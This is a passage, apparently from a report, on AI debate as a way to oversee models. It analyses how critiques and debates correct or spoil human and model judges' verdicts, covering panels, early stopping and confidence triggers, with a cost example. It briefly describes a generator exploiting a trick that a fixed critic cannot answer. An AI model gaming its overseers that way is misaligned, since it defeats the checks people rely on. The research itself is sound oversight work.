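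One problem shows how a stronger critique can win. A walker starts at the centre of a star-shaped tree with N arms of M nodes each, moves at random between neighbouring nodes, and paints every node it reaches. The program must calculate the average number of moves until every node is painted. A wrong solution used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1). The judge gave it a 59% chance of being correct after a critique that identified no input on which it failed. Another critique used the case of two arms with one node each, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the correct answer was 4. With that critique, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

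Arcadia presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the critic's calculation was wrong. The correct answer for this input is 5, because the walker needs one move to paint the first node, one to return and an average of three more to paint the other. The solution also fails on this input, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it had no chance to work through the numbers. The same confident arithmetic could have led it to reject a correct solution.

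If an ordinary critic works as well as an optimised one, developers could avoid much of the difficulty of training two opponents together. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, the generator did no better with a fixed critic than with the judge alone, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside it. Tests that use best-of-n selection may not reveal this need, because best-of-n only chooses among answers the model can already produce. A generator in full training can discover a trick on one problem and use it on thousands of others, and a fixed critic can't learn to answer it.

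## When a question is uncertain enough to debate

When a judge is already right about most questions, a debate can correct only a few verdicts but could overturn many correct ones. Whether to run a debate therefore depends on how uncertain the judge is beforehand.

### The break-even point

The trade-off that applies to a model's right and wrong answers also applies to a judge's right and wrong verdicts. If a is the judge's accuracy before the debate, c the correction rate and s the spoiling rate, then:

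change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × s

Debate raises a judge's accuracy only if c ÷ s is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the judge's accuracy before the debate, c is the share of its wrong answers that the debate corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the debate spoils. If the judge is right 85% of the time before the debate, the correction rate must be more than about 5.7 times the spoiling rate. If it is right 41.3% of the time, the correction rate only has to be more than about 0.7 times the spoiling rate. These thresholds come from arithmetic, not from an experiment, and they apply to anything that makes a judge reconsider.

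A judge with accuracy below 50% improves even if its verdicts are changed at random. Suppose one in five of a judge's verdicts is picked at random and replaced with the result of a coin toss. This corrects 10% of its wrong verdicts and makes 10% of its right ones wrong. Its accuracy rises by 1.7 percentage points if it started at 41.3%, but falls by 7 points if it started at 85%.

### People and models on the same questions

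Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments had judges with starting points close to both of these. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or paid for research into them and then gave up. The judges read three short turns from each side. The debaters had no hidden passage to quote from, but the human judges weren't allowed to look anything up. The researchers analysed 507 verdicts by humans and more than 75,000 by models.

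Among the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate and answered again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). It did not improve among the 80 people in the consultancy condition. The table also shows five models that judged debates without being told what to believe. Carro and colleagues report changed verdicts as shares of all verdicts. The rates below are calculated from those figures as shares of the verdicts that were initially wrong, or of those that were initially right.

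| Judge | Accuracy before → after | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Correction ÷ spoiling | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 35% | 10.5% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41% | 44% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 43% | 1.2% | 36 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 18% | 10.5% | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 30% | 6.4% | 4.6 | 6.3 |
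| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 63% | 6.1% | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 43% | 0% | no limit | 13.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and the people who read debates changed right verdicts to wrong ones at the same rate. But the people started with 54 wrong verdicts and 38 right ones, while Claude started with 28 wrong and 162 right. Even if Claude had also corrected wrong verdicts at the people's rate of 35%, its accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points. So the contrast between people and weaker models, which gives the paper its title, is partly due to how accurate each was at the start.

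GPT-5.2 improved because it changed only two of its 168 correct verdicts. Of the five models, only GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant change in accuracy (p = 0.044), though Claude's decline was close to significant (p = 0.068). The models' correction rates are rough estimates because each model started with only 14 to 30 wrong verdicts.

Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of people's wrong verdicts as debate did, but it also turned 44% of their right verdicts wrong. The consultant was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Debate did better mainly because people kept more of their right verdicts.

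Three small open models did worse than any judge in the table. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy, for example, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The order of the arguments explains much of this. Llama 3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 42.4% when it came second.

### What a balanced sample does to the baseline

The 41.3% doesn't estimate how often people are right about such questions. A program randomly removed responses from the larger group to keep the sample evenly split between people with true general beliefs and people with false ones, such as the belief that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers also wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief, so that people with that belief would tend to choose it.

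In the debates, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with a true general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with a false one. If 80% of the judges had held the true belief and each group had improved as much as it did, overall accuracy would have started at 53.4% and risen by 11.7 points instead of 16.3. The size of the benefit depends on the mix of judges, which the researchers chose.

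Random changes could also explain part of the rise, because the group started below 50%. They can't explain all of it, since they would make the correction and spoiling rates equal, and the correction rate was more than three times the spoiling rate.

Debate doesn't always help a judge that starts with low accuracy. When Carro and colleagues used a system prompt to give Claude Sonnet 4 the false general beliefs, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debates. It corrected 8% of its wrong verdicts and reversed 23 of its 26 correct ones. With the same kind of prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some judges may have been role-playing, which would make them poor stand-ins for people who are sincerely mistaken.

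Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not significantly better than guessing.

### Judges with strong beliefs

Most people have no firm opinion about mirror-image molecules, another of Carro and colleagues' topics, but many have one about COVID-19, the subject of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The correct answers came from a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against journal articles. GPT-4o argued both sides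 with access to relevant sources, and the judges could ask it questions.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The published figures imply that debate corrected 45% of wrong verdicts and overturned 15% of right ones, while consultancy corrected 46% and overturned 31%. As in Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. Its advantage came from overturning fewer right verdicts.

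Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that it helped the first group more, because their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. This difference arose because consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate. When a consultant argued against their correct verdict, they abandoned it in 46 of 76 sessions.

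The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, 64.2% and 62.0%. A person's general attitude to the pandemic did not predict well whether they could judge a particular claim, so the experiment is a weaker test of firmly held false beliefs than the recruitment suggests. Each person judged several claims, so the results are less certain than they would be if the 448 sessions were independent.

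GPT-4o, acting as a judge with the human participants' demographic details and beliefs in its prompt, reached 78.5% accuracy after debates. Without these details it reached 69.8%, about the same as the human participants. Rahman and colleagues see promise in such simulated judges. However, without the accuracies from before the debates, these figures don't show how much the debates contributed.

### Adding more judges

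If one judge is unsure, several might do better together. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence after the debate, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Weighting gave the highest accuracy of any method they tried with people, but it added the same 2.8 points (two groups out of 72) before and after the debate, so it didn't change the gain from debate.

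In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and prompted one copy to hold a different general belief from the other two. When the copies discussed a debate they had all read, those in the minority changed their verdict 25.1% of the time, and those in the majority 8.2%. Minority copies with the right answer were slightly more confident than those with the wrong one, but changed their verdict more often (25.8% versus 17.7%). In panels that mixed models and personas, minority members with the right answer changed their verdict less often than those with the wrong one (18.7% versus 25.8%).

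The paper has only weak evidence for its suggestion that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones in uniform panels, because the difference within those panels was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Only the effect of diversity in panels of seven was clearly larger than chance. The mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so the experiment can't show which of these protected minorities that were right.

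Requiring the three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. However, 4.1% of panels never agreed, and the researchers counted these as wrong, which could account for much of the drop.

### Uncertainty, hidden error and questions of value

Debate helps most when the judge is unsure, can check what the debaters say, and faces a critic that recognises errors better than the judge does. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less well when it must overturn a belief the judge already holds. That would help explain why people gained more from debate than the models did, since the models probably knew many of the relevant facts from training.

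Sometimes a model's own answers to a question disagree. Suppose three out of five samples answer 12 and two answer 15. This disagreement is real, so each side can defend an answer it actually produced, and a judge can concentrate on the step where the two solutions diverge. But a debate is worthwhile only if it gives better results than a vote among the samples, which requires no further sampling. The samples may also disagree because the question is ambiguous. For example, the largest city in a region may depend on whether suburbs count. Someone should clarify such a question before it is debated.

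When all the copies agree on a wrong answer, a vote will fail, and a copy told to object may attack the wrong step because it has the same gaps in its knowledge. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always had to defend the true statement, so even people who started out wrong heard an argument for the right answer. Copies that share an error might never propose the right answer. In that case, the correction has to come from outside, for instance from running a program, consulting a document or asking a different kind of model.

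Questions of value have no answer key, so correction and spoiling rates are undefined. Carro and colleagues left such questions out because a change of opinion would not show that anyone's judgment had improved. Debate can still separate the facts in a dispute from the values. How well cloth masks filter particles is a factual question, but whether a government should require masks also depends on how much weight people give to health, convenience and liberty. A debate can expose a false claim about filtering and present the strongest reasons on each side. The judge's verdict on whether to require masks is a preference, so a developer who used it as a reward for truthfulness would train a model to share the judge's values.

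### Debating only the uncertain verdicts

A developer can save money by running debates on only some questions, but this requires a signal for choosing them beforehand. Two obvious signals are low confidence in the first answer and disagreement among several sampled answers. Asking the model for its confidence costs almost nothing, whereas drawing five samples means paying for five answers to every question, including the easy ones.

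Rahman and colleagues report correction and spoiling rates for human judges at three levels of initial confidence. These rates show what a confidence trigger might achieve with such judges. The counts in the table are reconstructed from the reported percentages and match all of them.

| Judge's confidence before the debate | Debates | Right before | Right after | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled |
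|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 60 | 34 | 46 | 16 of 26 | 4 of 34 |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 159 | 89 | 106 | 35 of 70 | 18 of 89 |
| Strong (70–100%) | 229 | 160 | 162 | 23 of 69 | 21 of 160 |

After the 448 debates, the judges had 31 more correct verdicts than at the start, and 29 of these came from the 219 cases where the judge had low or moderate confidence. Debating only those cases and keeping the initial verdicts in the rest would have given a final accuracy of 69.6% instead of 70.1%, with about half as many debates.

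This estimate is optimistic because it uses the same data to choose the trigger and to test it. Carro and colleagues found a much smaller difference. People with low initial confidence gained about 4 to 5 points more than people with high confidence, a difference that could be due to chance.

Judges' confidence after the debate can also help decide which verdicts to accept. In a combined sample of Carro and colleagues' human judges, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were right. Even among verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, only 75.0% were right, and just 27.6% of verdicts met that standard. Confidence was a worse guide after consultancy, where it rose from 57 to 73 on average although accuracy did not improve.

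### When to stop a discussion

Another way to save computation is to start a discussion on every question but end it once further rounds no longer change much. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to seven instances of a model that judge answers together. The discussion ends early if all seven agree. Otherwise, a majority vote decides the question after at most ten rounds.

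The rule for stopping sooner works on a whole set of questions:

1. After each round, a program counts how many of the seven instances are right on each question.
2. It fits a curve to these counts. The curve combines two beta-binomial distributions, which describe the number of successes when the chance of success varies from case to case. Two are needed because on some questions nearly all the instances are right, and on others nearly all are wrong.
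3. It compares the curve with the one from the previous round, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions F:

D = max |F(this round) − F(previous round)|

4. It stops when D has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

Hu and colleagues tested this rule on six benchmarks with three or four models each, for 22 combinations. On average, it stopped the debate after about five of the ten rounds, and accuracy was 0.3 points lower than with all ten. The largest loss was 1.0 point. The reduction in computation is probably less than half, because questions on which all seven instances agreed would have ended early anyway.

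A majority vote on the first verdicts takes even less computation. The full discussion beat the vote in 15 of the 22 combinations, but its average advantage across all 22 was only 0.3 points. With early stopping, that advantage disappears. The effect of full discussion also varied by model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model on most of the benchmarks, gained on all six, by about 2 points on average, while Llama 3.1-8B lost 7.8 points on one set of reasoning problems.

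The rule also needs the answer key, since it counts how many instances are right. A developer could use it on questions with known answers to choose a number of rounds, then apply that number to new questions, but the rule can't identify which new questions are worth debating.

Stable verdicts can still be wrong. By the second round, Hu and colleagues' groups had mostly moved towards either seven right verdicts or none, and a group that has settled on the wrong verdict looks just as stable as one that has settled on the right one. Hu and colleagues also prove that discussion beats voting, but the proof assumes that at least one instance starts with the right understanding of the question, so it doesn't cover cases where all the instances share an error.

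### Errors that no trigger catches

A rule that starts a debate only when confidence is low or there is disagreement can miss cases where a model is confidently wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, 69 of the 165 wrong verdicts (42%) came from people with strong confidence, so a rule that started debates only below 70% confidence would have missed them. Debating these cases would have helped little, since debate corrected 23 of the wrong verdicts but turned 21 right ones wrong.

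Models can even be more confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones. Carro and colleagues tested how well confidence after the debate distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones in panels of models. A randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% to 89% of the time among models prompted with true general beliefs, but only 10% to 37% of the time among models prompted with false beliefs. The models prompted with false beliefs were most confident when their verdict matched the false belief, so a rule that debated their least confident verdicts would have tended to select right verdicts and miss the errors.

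The prompts caused these errors, so the errors may be more consistent than natural ones. But Gemma-3-4B's confidence was high even when no prompt stated a belief. In one test, the researchers altered its internal activations to make it resemble people likely to hold true beliefs. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 28.4% after the debates, while its confidence stayed at about 94%.

A developer can estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote, rather than by asking it. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested this in debates about essay scores between two instances of GPT-4o-mini, measuring how often a seriously flawed argument had lower word probabilities than a sound one. It did about 80% of the time for the model that argued for a score and about 63% for its critic, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are preliminary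 and probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the best. Another model decided which arguments were flawed, so the test doesn't show whether word probabilities can identify wrong answers.

The practical remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged answers, using a method that doesn't share the model's errors. This won't find every confident mistake, but it will show how common they are.

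### A decision for one batch of answers

Suppose a developer has a judge's first verdicts on 1,000 programs, and 850 of the verdicts are right and 150 are wrong. A single critique followed by a new verdict costs $0.80, and a full debate costs $1.60. A wrong verdict costs $20, whether it approves a bad program or rejects a good one. All these numbers are assumptions, although the prices of the critique and the debate are close to those in Elasky and colleagues' puzzle experiments.

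The judge was unsure about 300 verdicts, including 100 of the wrong ones. It was confident about the other 700, including 50 wrong ones. The developer has measured the following results on similar programs with known answers:

- **Unsure verdicts:** A critique corrects 50 of the 100 wrong verdicts and spoils 10 of the 200 right ones. A full debate corrects 54 and spoils 10.
- **Confident verdicts:** A critique corrects 10 of the 50 wrong verdicts and spoils 7 of the 650 right ones. A full debate corrects 11 and spoils 7.

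| Plan | Wrong verdicts left | Cost of checking | Total cost, including errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 150 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Critique of unsure verdicts | 110 | $240 | $2,440 |
| Full debate on unsure verdicts | 106 | $480 | $2,600 |
| Critique of all verdicts | 107 | $800 | $2,940 |
| Full debate on all verdicts | 102 | $1,600 | $3,640 |

At these prices, the developer should ask for a single critique of the unsure verdicts, which prevents 40 errors for $240, or $6 each. A full debate on the same verdicts prevents four more errors for another $240, so it pays only if an error costs more than $60. Debating the confident verdicts too prevents another four errors for an additional $1,120, which pays only if an error costs more than $280. Critiquing every verdict is never the best plan here, because debating only the unsure ones leaves fewer errors and costs less.

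The ranking depends mostly on the spoiling rate. If a critique spoiled 50 of the 200 right but unsure verdicts instead of 10, it would spoil as many verdicts as it corrected, and the developer would have paid $240 for no net gain in accuracy. The developer has to measure both the correction rate and the spoiling rate on questions with known answers that resemble the new ones.

The cheapest plan leaves all 50 confident errors in place. To check that estimate, the developer can have someone thoroughly test 50 of the 700 unflagged programs. If the estimate is right, the test should find three or four wrong verdicts. If it finds ten, there are probably about 140 among the 700, and the judge's confidence is a poor guide to what to debate.
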